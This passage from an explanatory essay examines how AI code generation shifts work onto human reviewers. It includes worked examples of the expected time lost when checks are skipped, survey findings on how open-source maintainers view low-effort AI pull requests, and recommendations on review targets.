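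Some of v should fall. Developers can ask for smaller changes and write down the expected results first, and rules like Meta's can let people skip reading the safest changes. The part that depends on knowing the system will be harder to reduce. Someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews at the Jellyfish firms, and a company can't quickly hire people who know its own code. The evidence therefore suggests that checking is a bottleneck now and that part of the bottleneck is temporary.

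Chen and Stratton's projections depend heavily on whether review speeds up. If review stays as slow as it is, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The details of five-year projections for a new technology are guesswork, but output rises in their model even if review stays slow.

### People who did not ask for the code

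The formula adds g and v as if one person spent all of that time. In an open-source project, a stranger generates the code and a maintainer, often unpaid, checks it. Suppose a contributor spends 3 minutes on each of ten generated pull requests, 30 minutes in total, and one is good enough to merge. If each takes 20 minutes to review, the maintainer has spent 200 minutes to obtain a change that would have taken 40 minutes to write. The contributor doesn't see that review time and may honestly report that AI saved time.

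In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a minor issue or a major problem, including 25.9% who chose "major problem". Some commented that these submissions lacked context, had nobody accountable for them, or merely repeated a tool's output. The survey asked about perceptions, so it doesn't show how many hours maintainers lose. The results do suggest that most maintainers see a difference between more contributions and more useful ones, which helps to explain bans like Rust's.

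The same shift happens inside companies, though there the reviewer is paid and can talk to the author in person. He et al. cite earlier research in which the added output concentrated maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, whose time is the hardest to replace.

### The cost of skipped checks

Suppose a developer accepts the first version of the easy-to-check function without checking it, and each faulty version takes 120 minutes to repair later. The expected time is 3 + 0.4 × 120 = 51 minutes, which is longer than with checking.

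If a better model succeeds on 95% of attempts, a developer who skips the check spends 3 + 0.05 × 120 = 9 minutes on average, while one who checks spends almost 16, even if the check catches every error. The developer is therefore right to skip the check for a function whose failure wastes two hours. But if a failure wastes 2,000 minutes because it corrupts the shop's order records, skipping the check takes 103 minutes on average. Both functions will be correct 19 times out of 20, so daily experience won't help the developer tell which kind of function they are dealing with.

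Whether firms are skipping more checks is disputed. Woodruff had written that when output triples, most teams end up approving changes without properly reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing that review at the Jellyfish firms had become longer and produced more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The company had also set a public target for merged pull requests, and unread changes counted towards it as much as carefully read ones. Both findings can be true, because an average over 655 firms can include many where reviewers read less.

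When people stop checking, approval times fall and more changes go in, so the usual measures of productivity improve, at least for a while. The problems appear later, as an expense for another team or as an incident like those on Amazon's shopping site. He and his colleagues recommend that companies accompany any target for output with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody has read.
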